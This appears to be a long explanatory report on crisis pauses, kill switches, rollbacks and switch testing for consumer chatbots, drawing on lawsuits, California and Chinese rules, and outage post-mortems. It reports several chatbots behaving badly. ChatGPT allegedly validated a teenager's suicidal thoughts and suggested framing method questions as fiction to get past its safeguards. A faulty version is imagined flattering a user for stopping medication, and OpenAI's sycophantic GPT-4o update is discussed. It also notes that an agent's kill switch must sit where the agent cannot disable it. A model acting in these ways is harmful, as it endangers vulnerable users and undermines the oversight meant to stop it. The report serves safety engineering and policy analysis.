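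Critics, many of whom had experience of mental illness, pointed out that a stalker or bully could subscribe and learn when a victim was most vulnerable. Some people said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently. The tweets were already public, but the app changed who was likely to notice them and when. OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids the main flaw in this design because the person at risk chooses who receives the alert and can remove that contact at any time.

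Software that monitors pupils' school accounts can raise many false alarms, and when adults act on its alerts, children can be hospitalised against their will. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, had received about 1,200 alerts in ten months from a system called Gaggle, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including some prompted by homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. That count does not show how many of those children needed hospital care.

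Monitoring also creates records that can leak. Reporters from the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times* asked a school district in Washington state for documents about its monitoring and received almost 3,500 pieces of pupils' writing that had not been properly redacted, including accounts of depression and suicidal thoughts. A chatbot company that stores flagged conversations for reviewers would hold a similar archive.

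Monitoring may still do more good than harm. When RAND reviewed such software in 2023, school staff said that alerts had identified pupils at risk whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. RAND also found very little evidence on how accurate the alerts were or whether they reduced suicide. Thousands of schools had used the software for years, but the question remained open because few schools or suppliers had measured the results. A chatbot company could avoid that mistake by recording from the start how many alerts its reviewers reject and what happens after the rest.

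### Hundreds of flags in Raine v. OpenAI

An alarm can also fail after the software has detected the danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him information about methods.

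Adam's parents say in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and gave 23 of them a score above 90%. They say that despite these flags, nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could have helped.

In its reply to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had worked around its safeguards. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself gave him the workaround by telling him it could discuss methods if he was asking for a story.

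The counts of 377 flags and 100 referrals can both be right. If they are, the software repeatedly detected the danger while the chatbot kept giving the same mild response. Like Knight Capital's 97 emails, the flags did not work as an alarm. A simple rule could have changed that, such as sending a conversation to a reviewer after the third message with a score above 90%. It is impossible to know whether a reviewer would have saved Adam's life.

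Such a rule also has to count failed referrals. If a user has been shown a crisis line 20 times and is still describing plans, the referrals are not working for them, and the chatbot or a reviewer should try something else.

### California's proposed crisis pause

In February 2026 Gail Pellerin, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a bill that would have made a crisis pause compulsory. The first version of AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, set the pause at 20 minutes. An amendment in April replaced the fixed time with human review, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The amended bill would have worked as follows:

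1. The company publishes its policy on users in crisis and monitors conversations for a "credible crisis expression". This is a statement that, read in context, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Matching keywords alone is not enough.
2. At the first such statement, the chatbot immediately acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek human support and displays the 988 crisis line. It also warns that a second statement within 72 hours will start a pause.
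3. At the second statement, the chatbot stops replying. The user sees a message explaining that the pause is meant to interrupt rumination, or going over the same distressing thoughts, and will last until a person has reviewed the chat.
4. An employee or agent of the company reads the statement in context, decides what to do under the published policy and records the reasons. The decision may be to resume the chat, suspend the account, or notify a contact or the authorities. The chatbot can't resume before then.

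The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or give the user a diagnosis or risk rating. From 2028, it would have had to report on its pauses every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

The man in the invented case made two such statements within minutes. If the software counted both, the first would have triggered the warning and the second the pause. But the bill set no deadline for the review, so he might have waited from Sunday night until Monday morning with a phone number and a blocked chat. The bill also did not require the reviewer to have clinical training.

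Requiring two statements would prevent many false pauses, but only if the classifier's errors were independent. In the service with 9,985 false alerts a week, a wrongly flagged user would have about a 0.43% chance of a second, unrelated false alert in the next 72 hours, so about 43 people a week would face an unnecessary pause. But someone writing a novel about suicide will set off the classifier repeatedly. If half of the wrongly flagged users set off a second alert within 72 hours, there would be about 5,000 unnecessary pauses a week. Users would also learn from the warning how to avoid a pause.

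Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a California provider of suicide prevention services, sponsored the bill. It argued that chatbots can't give people in crisis proper care and that timely human intervention can reduce the danger within minutes. The state's family physicians' academy and two associations of social care providers also supported the bill. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, recommended that the board, which licenses therapists, support it too.

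Two industry groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the definition could cover speech unrelated to a crisis, that human review threatened users' privacy, and that fixed procedures would stop companies from adopting better clinical practice. The arithmetic above supports the first objection. The privacy objection is harder to address, because without human review the pause would have to end on a timer or at the user's request.

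The California Broadband & Video Association wanted a narrower definition of a companion chatbot, borrowed from New York law, that would separate AI companions from general-purpose tools. That definition could have excluded many products involved in the cases that prompted the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 11 cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to or encouraged self-harm or suicide, and seven involved ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. Those products have far more users than companion apps, so the list does not show that they are more dangerous per user.

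California State Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026) passed three Assembly committees by votes of 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0. It passed the Assembly and reached the Senate on 21 May, but Pellerin had three hearings cancelled in June, the last on 26 June. The bill still needed approval from two Senate committees, and the two-year session ended on 31 August, so it appears to have died without a Senate vote.

### What the law requires instead

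California already had a weaker rule. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companion chatbot platforms from operating without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

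SB 243 does not require a company to pause a chat, alert anyone or have a person review the case. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals, so requiring companies to count referrals would not necessarily have changed his case. The yearly count will also be hard to interpret, since it could rise because more users were in danger or because a company's classifier had become more sensitive.

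A second law, Adam's Law, adds requirements for protecting children. It is named after Adam Raine, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) carries its text. From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar crisis line, or do both. It can't notify a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, and if it does notify one, it must tell the child.

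The earlier June text, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), required companies to alert parents within 12 hours whenever a linked account showed a substantial risk of harm to the child. The final law requires notice "as soon as practicable" and lets companies choose the direct connection instead. That option makes sense for a child whose parents are part of the problem, but it also lets companies leave supportive parents uninformed. Adam's parents backed the law, calling it "a serious and much needed step forward" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

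Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Companies will have to decide what to show a child who reaches that limit during a crisis.

China's rules for human-like AI services go further in requiring companies to alert other people. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that when a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. When a user's life is in danger, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details users supply when they register. A violation that endangers someone's life or health and causes harm can bring a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about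 $30,000).

China's draft rules would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private chat could make matters worse. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in full into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026), has no explicit takeover duty. It requires companies to take "necessary measures", such as providing assistance, and lets them choose which ones.

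| Rule | Who it protects | Response to a serious risk | Human review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Users of companion platforms in California | Refer to a crisis service | Not required | In force |
| AB 1988 | Users of companion chatbots in California | Warn, then pause at the second statement | Required before the chat resumes | Apparently dead |
| Adam's Law | Children using companion chatbots in California | Notify a parent or connect to a crisis line | Not required | Applies from July 2027 |
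| China's interim measures | Users of emotional AI services in China | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Not explicitly required | In force |

The Chinese duty to call a user's emergency contact applies to adults who may never have wanted that person to know. OpenAI's opt-in scheme lets users choose, but it can't help the many people who don't enrol. People who feel isolated may be especially unlikely to have someone to nominate.

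### Hanging up or staying

Supporters of a pause point out that suicidal crises are often short. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, describes a state like tunnel vision, in which people can't see any other way to stop the pain and don't realise that they are unlikely to feel as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours. If the chatbot is agreeing with them or helping them plan, each further reply may prolong the crisis. Its safeguards may also weaken as the conversation gets longer. One lawsuit summarised by the Assembly committee alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old Texan for four hours before his death. If that account is accurate, almost any interruption would have been better than another reply.

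Yet Whiteside wants chatbots to continue the conversation, connect users with other people, and become more directive as distress rises. In an acute crisis, she would have the chatbot offer to connect the user to 988 and keep suggesting ways to reduce stress while the user is on the line. She also belongs to a coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts that has urged AI companies to avoid "carceral responses", which rely on police or confinement.

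Some trial evidence supports continuing a conversation long enough to help the user act on a referral. In 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service. Software identified users who might be in crisis, and some of them received a short automated exchange about their reasons for not using crisis services, along with the usual referral. These users were 23% more likely than the others to report using a crisis service afterwards. The trial relied on self-reports and did not measure suicide attempts.

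In an older trial, Motto and Bostrom (2001) followed 843 people who had refused further treatment after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal thoughts. Hospital staff sent half of them short, friendly letters for five years. That half had a lower suicide rate, most clearly in the first two years, although later trials of similar messages have had mixed results. The letters came from people and asked for nothing in return, so the trial is little help in deciding whether a chatbot should keep talking, but it does give a reason to check on someone after a crisis.

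No published trial appears to have tested crisis pauses in chatbots. AB 1988's preamble cited research in which pauses reduced emotional intensity, but that research came from crisis counselling, where a counsellor is present during the pause. A person whose chat is blocked may have no one with them.

Anthropic ruled out letting Claude end chats with users at imminent risk because it put their wellbeing first. It had introduced the chat-ending feature mainly as a precaution, in case its models have some form of welfare that abusive conversations could harm. Even when a user is abusive, Claude is supposed to try several times to redirect the conversation before ending it, and the user can start a new chat immediately. Keeping Claude in a conversation with a user at risk is easy to defend when it is responding well, but it would not protect the user from a model that had begun to encourage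 self-harm.

A company can avoid much of the dilemma by stopping the model without ending the conversation, as in a category 2 stop on a machine. In the invented case, when the man writes that his family would be better off without him, the software might move him to the company's most reliable model. That model would ask him directly whether he is thinking of suicide and offer to connect him to a crisis line. Research has found no sign that asking about suicide makes people more suicidal.

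When a user writes that he will not be here tomorrow, the model stops generating replies and the chatbot shows messages written by clinicians instead. These messages stay on the screen, offer a call or text chat with one tap, and suggest simple things to do while he waits. The user can press a button to say that he is writing fiction, which moves the chat to the front of the reviewers' queue but does not restart the model. The company tells users when they sign up that a person may read their chats, and the first message repeats this. If the user has a trusted contact, the reviewer decides whether to alert that person.

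The reviewer should have a deadline, perhaps 15 minutes, and a second reviewer should take over if the first misses it. If the alert was false, the chat resumes with a brief apology. If it was real, the company uses its most reliable model for the user's chats over the next few days and has it check how the user is when they return.

Nobody has shown that this design saves lives, and the clinicians' messages could feel as cold as having the chat closed. The company could test parts of it ethically by giving every flagged user access to a crisis line and randomly varying the wording or the way the chatbot transfers them. It should measure how many people reach a human and ask them later whether the interruption helped.

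## Building and testing the off switch

A crisis pause stops one conversation. A company also needs switches that stop a feature, an update or the whole service. Engineers can build most of them from ordinary parts, such as a setting that servers check before each reply. It is harder to make sure a switch still works when someone finally uses it months later.

### From harms to switches

Teams should start by listing harms, because if they start with the controls, they may end up with a single switch so disruptive that nobody dares to use it. For each harm, engineers write down who gets hurt, how quickly, and which part of the product causes it. They then look for the narrowest shutdown that would stop it. If the memory feature shows one person's details to another, for example, they can turn off memory and leave the rest of the chatbot running. The faster the harm, the more of the response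 should be automated. Dangerous instructions can do damage as soon as they appear, while a chatbot that has begun to flatter people harms them over hours or days, which leaves time for an engineer to check.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts 20 ways to restrict a released model into five groups. The last column of the table below shows how they apply to a consumer chatbot.

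| Group | Examples from the paper | Possible use in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some people, or keep access only for an approved list | Close a scammer's account |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts or users | Ration a fallback that has too few servers |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, reset sessions, limit autonomy | Turn off memory |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit tools | Stop answering questions about medicines |
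| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Withdraw a bad update |

The paper is about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but its milder measures, like session resets, suit consumer chatbots well. O'Brien and colleagues propose resets to limit what a model can do. In a chatbot, resets would also cut short the long conversations in which safeguards tend to weaken. But they make the chatbot forget what the user said, including any warning signs, so a reset should carry over a short safety note like the ones OpenAI keeps.

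O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering a reply, and a high one for a shutdown. This only helps a company that has built the gentle measures. A company that can only shut down the whole service will tend to delay acting.

### Layers, owners and actions

Engineers can often stop the same system in several places. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a kill switch by its intervention level (the layer of technology where it acts), its action and its owner (whoever has the technical control to carry out that action). The levels range from chips and data centres to software and networks, and each has narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator could block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole site.

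For a consumer chatbot, the scheme might look like this:

| Layer | Narrow action | Broad action | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which receives every message | Block one reply | Close the service | Chatbot company |
| Account | Suspend one user | Restrict all users under 18 | Chatbot company |
| Feature setting | Turn off memory | Turn off every optional feature | Chatbot company |
| Model routing | Return 5% of users to the old version | Return everyone to it | Chatbot company or the model's supplier |
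| Server | Remove one faulty group | Shut down all of them | Chatbot company or a cloud provider |

The gateway is the natural place to close the whole service, because every message passes through it and it can still show users an explanation. Updates can be reversed in model routing. Feature settings work well for turning off memory or voice, as long as the company's servers check them. If the phone app does the checking, people who haven't installed the latest version may keep the feature.

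A chatbot that can act for its users also needs a control that cuts off its access to other systems. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent uses to reach those systems. An operator can apply it to one request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. A similar control could block a consumer chatbot from reading a user's email while letting it continue to answer questions.

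A company that rents its model or its servers also has to know whom to call outside working hours. Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever orders a shutdown to know how to reach the mechanism's owner and how to verify that the stop worked. To verify a stop, the company could have test accounts in each region send a message every few seconds, and treat the stop as complete only when the withdrawn version no longer replies to any of them.

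### Locked out of the controls

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers found within minutes what was breaking ChatGPT, but they could not remove it. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* recounts that they had installed a new monitoring program on all the company's server clusters. Thousands of machines began sending resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software that administers each cluster, and overwhelmed it in most of the large clusters. A trial on a smaller cluster had shown no problem.

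Alerts went off at 3:13pm. By 3:16, when customers first noticed trouble, OpenAI's engineers had identified the cause, but they needed the control plane to remove the program and couldn't get into it. They shrank clusters, blocked new requests and added capacity until they regained access. The last services recovered at 7:38pm. OpenAI promised to build emergency access that would work in any circumstances.

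A switch should therefore run on separate servers with a separate login, for the same reasons that process plants separate their protection systems from their controls. The people on duty also need instructions and phone numbers they can read while the company's network is down. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* adds that an agent's switch should sit outside the model's reasoning, so that the agent can't ignore or disable it. This is easier for a chatbot that only writes text, but the company still has to make sure none of the chatbot's tools can change its settings.

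### Fallbacks and rollbacks

The right fallback depends on the reason for the stop. When Claude Fable's safeguards stop a query, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model in most cases, but blocks some queries outright, including attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. A weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's capabilities. A companion chatbot is more likely to do harm through poor judgement, and a weaker model's judgement may be worse. In Peart and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 responded adequately to hints of distress far less often than Claude Opus 5.

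A fallback also needs enough servers. Early in a rollout, the old version still has nearly all of its servers, but once everyone has moved to the new version, engineers usually reuse them. If the old version has kept enough servers for 5% of traffic, sending everyone back at once would give it 20 times the load it can handle. The company should know how long it takes to load the old version onto more servers, and count that time as part of the rollback.

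Even with enough servers, a rollback can fail as Knight Capital's did, because the old version no longer fits the system around it. The old model may misread a newer system prompt or try to call a tool that engineers have since renamed. Memory is the most awkward problem. Suppose the faulty version praised a woman for stopping her medicine, then saved a note that she "feels better without it". After the rollback, the older model may treat that note as fact. The flattering replies also remain in her conversation, and a model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives.

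Engineers can reduce these problems by storing each release as a bundle of the weights, system prompt, settings, tool definitions and classifiers that they tested together. They can label every saved memory with the version that wrote it, and hide the doubtful ones after a rollback. They should also run the nightly test questions on the fallback bundle, with current memories and tools, since it may stop working properly even if nobody changes it.

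The older version may have its own faults. Users may since have found ways around its safeguards, and the update may have fixed something worse than the fault it introduced. O'Brien and colleagues say that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions too when it can't tell whether they share the problem. For most chatbot faults, running the same tests on both versions will quickly show whether they do.

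### Choices to settle in advance

Requiring two people to approve a stop prevents some mistakes but slows the response. Suppose each person on call answers within ten minutes nine times in ten. If two named people must approve, both will answer in time only 81% of the time. If any two of five can approve, the figure is 99.95%, assuming they miss calls independently, which is optimistic during a public holiday. For narrow stops that are easy to undo, one person should be enough. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker could pull to halt the production line, and to Amazon's version, which lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Restarting is less urgent, so it can wait for a second person.

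The company also has to decide what happens when a monitor fails. The chatbot can carry on unwatched, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic, describes a third option called "fail stale" in *Code Orange*, its 2026 account of making its network more reliable. If a new configuration is unreadable, the system keeps using the last one that worked. If there is none, it fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than no service. Cloudflare's filter for automated traffic now fails open, since letting some bots through is better than taking customers' websites offline.

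A suicide-risk classifier is a harder case. Failing stale would mean going back to its previous version, which is reasonable if that version still runs. If it doesn't, switching to a cautious mode seems better than failing open or closed. That mode would use the most reliable model, turn off role play, and show a crisis line on every screen.

The switch's own settings should also fail stale, meaning that a server that can't reach the settings service should keep following the last instruction it received. The server should store that instruction on disk so that a restart does not erase it. Software that assumes "on" when it gets no answer would turn a withdrawn feature back on during the next network fault.

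Software can usually let replies in progress finish, as in a category 1 stop on a machine, unless the replies are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues want software to automatically block text such as instructions for making a pathogen, because the damage is done once the user has it. Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a company would have to hold back the latest words, perhaps 100, until a classifier has checked them. At 50 words a second, that delays the reply by two seconds. Engineers must also stop work that the user can't see, such as scheduled messages, and either finish or undo half-completed actions like a restaurant booking.

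Users should know when a switch has changed what they are getting. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for a safeguard that limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models without telling users. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the company's decision to make the safeguard visible but wanted it removed. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026), flagged requests now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden limits also make a company's own alarms less reliable, because users who hit a limit may report that the model has got worse.

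A notice should explain what has changed, what still works and when the next update will come. It does not have to reveal which phrase set off a classifier. Cloudflare posts updates at fixed intervals during an outage, for example every 30 or 60 minutes, even when it has nothing new to report. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting customers with safety-critical uses first, such as developers of mental health apps.

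Stopping a chatbot can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Restarting a server clears its working memory, and a rollback may overwrite the faulty settings. The switch should automatically save the release bundle, routing records and alarm readings, along with who used the switch, when and why. It should save these in parallel with the stop, so that copying files never delays the shutdown. Engineers should also keep the faulty version on an isolated server so they can reproduce the problem. Saved private conversations need stricter limits, with a named group of readers and a deletion date.

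### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's engineers took down more than a quarter of the company's web traffic by following the standard procedure for a kill switch. They were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's firewall holds part of each request in memory to inspect it for attacks, and the engineers were gradually raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During this change, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

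They used the firewall's kill switch, which they had used several times before to disable misbehaving rules. The switch sent its instruction through a system that updates every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The testing tool used a rule with the action "execute", which makes the server run another set of rules. Nobody had applied the kill switch to an "execute" rule before.

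The switch correctly skipped the rule. Other code then collected the results, assuming that every "execute" rule had produced some. It looked for a results object that did not exist, and the program failed. The bug had been there for years. Affected servers answered almost every request with an error.

Cloudflare sent the instruction at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Customers on the newer version of its software were unaffected because it is written in a programming language that prevents this type of error.

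Most of those 25 minutes came after the alerts. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks later, reports that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both this outage and a longer one on 18 November. Some internal systems had also gone down with the network. The company has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services.

The testing tool posed no urgent problem, so the engineers gained nothing by using a switch that acted everywhere at once. Trying it on a few servers first would probably have exposed the bug within seconds. Even in a real emergency, a short trial can be worth the delay. Suppose a faulty chatbot sends 400 extra harmful replies a minute. If the switch acts on 1% of servers for 30 seconds before it reaches the rest, users receive about 200 more of those replies, and the company learns whether the switch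 crashes its servers. That delay seems acceptable if the replies are flattering, but perhaps not if they leak private data.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, still strongly favours kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and so new ways to fail. In another example, Cloudflare traces an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change its engineers made as part of its programme to prevent outages.

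A working switch can still be slow. *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Google had shipped new code with a "red button" to turn it off, but the faulty part never ran during the gradual rollout because only a certain policy change would trigger it. When such a change occurred, the software crashed in every region. Cyber Security News reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed the red button within 40.

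### How often to test a switch

A broken switch can look exactly like a working one until somebody uses it. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to industrial safety systems, calls such failures "dormant". Safety engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the switch won't work when someone needs it:

PFD ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With one hidden failure in ten years and a test every year, the probability is 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.4%.

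A chatbot's switch will probably break more often than that, because engineers keep changing the software around it. If they release an update every week and one update in 50 breaks the switch, it will break about once a year.

| Time between tests | One hidden failure in ten years | One hidden failure a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 37% |
| One month | 0.4% | 4% |
| One week | 0.1% | 1% |
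| One day | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The formula works only when the answer is small, so in the top row it would give 50% instead of 37%. If failures occur at a constant rate, the exact version is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* also limits the formula to systems that face a real demand no more than once a year, and calls for tests to be much more frequent than demands, because otherwise a failure may first be discovered in an emergency. The formula therefore suits a whole-service stop but not a crisis pause, which a large service might use hundreds of times a week. For crisis pauses, the company can count how many fail.

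Many tests check only part of a switch. HSE gives the example of a valve with 0.016 hidden failures a year and a full test every four years, for a failure probability of 3.2%. A partial test, in which the valve moves without closing completely, can detect failures that make up 0.009 of that rate. Running it every three months brings the probability down to

0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 ≈ 1.5%

Running the partial test every hour would barely help, because the failures it can't detect contribute 1.4% on their own. For a chatbot, a partial test might confirm that a setting has changed without checking whether the servers have applied it.

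Even the full test misses some failures. SINTEF describes a gas detector with a special port for test gas. The detector will pass the test even if dirt has blocked the main ports, where gas from a real leak would enter. Cloudflare's kill switch had a similar gap. Staff could have tested it every day on "block" rules without finding the bug in "execute" rules. Each switch therefore needs a test for every kind of thing it might have to stop.

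Drills alone can't confirm the figures in the table. Twelve successful monthly drills show, with 95% confidence, only that the switch fails less than 22% of the time. The company needs about 300 successes in a row to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. An automated daily test could produce that many within a year.

### Drills on live traffic

A test on a spare server leaves out the real load, network and staff. On 7 April 2026, Cloudflare held a drill in which more than 200 staff practised using its emergency access. After its 2024 outage, OpenAI planned to release bad changes on purpose, to check that its systems would detect and reverse them.

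A chatbot company can do the same with a harmless planted fault. Engineers could release a version that adds an invisible code word to its replies, and set an alarm to detect it. The drill begins with staff accounts, then moves to 1% of users at a quiet hour. The engineers measure the time from the first marked reply to the alarm, from the alarm to the decision to shut the version off, and from that decision to the last marked reply anywhere. They should also check that the fallback can handle the traffic and that they can switch the new version back on.

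Staff should practise crisis pauses with scripted conversations on test accounts, because a pause could hurt a real user in distress.

Some drills should be unannounced, since a team that knows the date will be prepared. Real stops can also count as tests. SINTEF accepts this for industrial plants if the records provide as much information as a test would and someone identifies which parts of the system did not operate.

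### Restarting

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between containing an incident and fixing its cause. A rollback usually does only the former, and it takes away the pressure to do the latter. Before a withdrawn version returns, the company should be able to meet these conditions:

1. Engineers can explain the fault, and have a test that the withdrawn version fails.
2. The repaired version passes that test and does no worse on the others.
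3. Someone has tested the kill switch and the fallback since the incident.
4. Staff have dealt with lasting effects, such as false memories, and told the people concerned.

O'Brien and colleagues want outside auditors to help test the repair. They also want an "extremely high bar" for models that have proved capable of catastrophic failure, which would be excessive for a chatbot that put Thai characters into English answers but reasonable for one that had encouraged suicide. They warn that a company that has promised constant service can come under pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon, and suggest writing exceptions into its contracts.

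The version that returns may have new restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the model came back with a new classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic expected to refine it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that retraining a different classifier, for biology, made it trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at the model's launch.

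A restart can also cause a second outage. When OpenAI's clusters came back in December 2024, many services tried to download what they needed at once and overloaded some of the clusters again. In June 2025, one large Google region took longer to recover than the others as its tasks restarted. A chatbot's users add to the load, because many will have been pressing "try again" throughout the outage.

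### A switch plan for a companion app

Consider a hypothetical companion app with 200,000 daily users. It rents its model from a larger developer and adds its own characters, a long-term memory, and messages that the characters send when a user has been away. Its switch plan fits on one page:

| Harm | What stops, and where | Trigger | Fallback | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply contains instructions for self-harm | The reply, at the gateway | Software | A supportive message and a crisis line | Before the user sees it |
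| A user appears to be in immediate danger | The model, in that conversation | Software, then a reviewer | Clinicians' messages and a call button | 5 seconds |
| Memory reveals one user's details to another | Memory, by feature setting | Any engineer | Characters without long-term memory | 2 minutes |
| Characters pressure absent users to return | Scheduled messages, by feature setting; the queue empties too | Any engineer | No messages | 5 minutes |
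| Romantic role play reaches children | Role play, for all accounts not confirmed as adult | Any engineer | A plain assistant | 5 minutes |
| An update endorses harmful plans | The new release, by model routing | Duty engineer, or software at a higher threshold | The previous bundle | 10 minutes |
| The supplier withdraws its model | The main model, by model routing | Software | A second supplier's model | 5 minutes |
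| A serious fault has no clear cause | The whole service, at the gateway | Any two of five people on call | A page with an explanation and a crisis line | 15 minutes |

At its busiest, the app sends 3,000 replies a minute, but the second supplier has agreed to provide only 1,000. During a switch, the app limits how many messages each user can send and gives priority to conversations with signs of distress. It also notifies all users that the characters may sound different for a while.

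If the crisis classifier stops responding, the app tries the classifier's previous version. If that also fails for a minute, the app enters the cautious mode described earlier and pages the duty engineer. The switches run on a different hosting company's servers from the app, and two managers keep the login details on a device that does not need the office network.

An automated test operates every switch on staff accounts each day, and a drill on live traffic follows once a month, except for the crisis pause. Suppose each switch breaks once a year, and the daily test detects 80% of the failures while the monthly drill detects the rest. The chance that a given switch will fail in an emergency is

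0.8 × (1/365)/2 + 0.2 × (1/12)/2 ≈ 0.9%

With only two drills a year, it would be about 5%.

After a bad update, the company releases the repaired version to staff for a day and then to 1% of users, or 2,000 people. If it grades one reply per user, that sample is big enough to reveal a large fault, because distinguishing a harmful-reply rate of 6% from one of 2% takes about 620 replies from each version. Distinguishing 1.5% from 1% takes about 12,900 from each, so the next stage is 10% of users, or 20,000 people, for at least two days. The company compares their replies with an equally large sample from the old version before releasing the repaired one to everyone.

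If the company has closed the whole service, it readmits a tenth of its users every five minutes, starting with those whose conversations showed signs of distress. Everyone is back within 45 minutes, though engineers can halt this at any step if errors rise.

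## What happened when companies pulled or rolled back a chatbot

Companies that publicly pulled a faulty chatbot usually got their first warning early, and most of the delay came after that warning. OpenAI's testers had doubts about a flattering version of ChatGPT before it launched. The charity behind an eating-disorder chatbot received a complaint about its diet advice seven months before taking it down.

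### Why OpenAI released a flattering model

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best documented of these cases. The company published two accounts of it, and the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Engineers built many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back each day when they used it.

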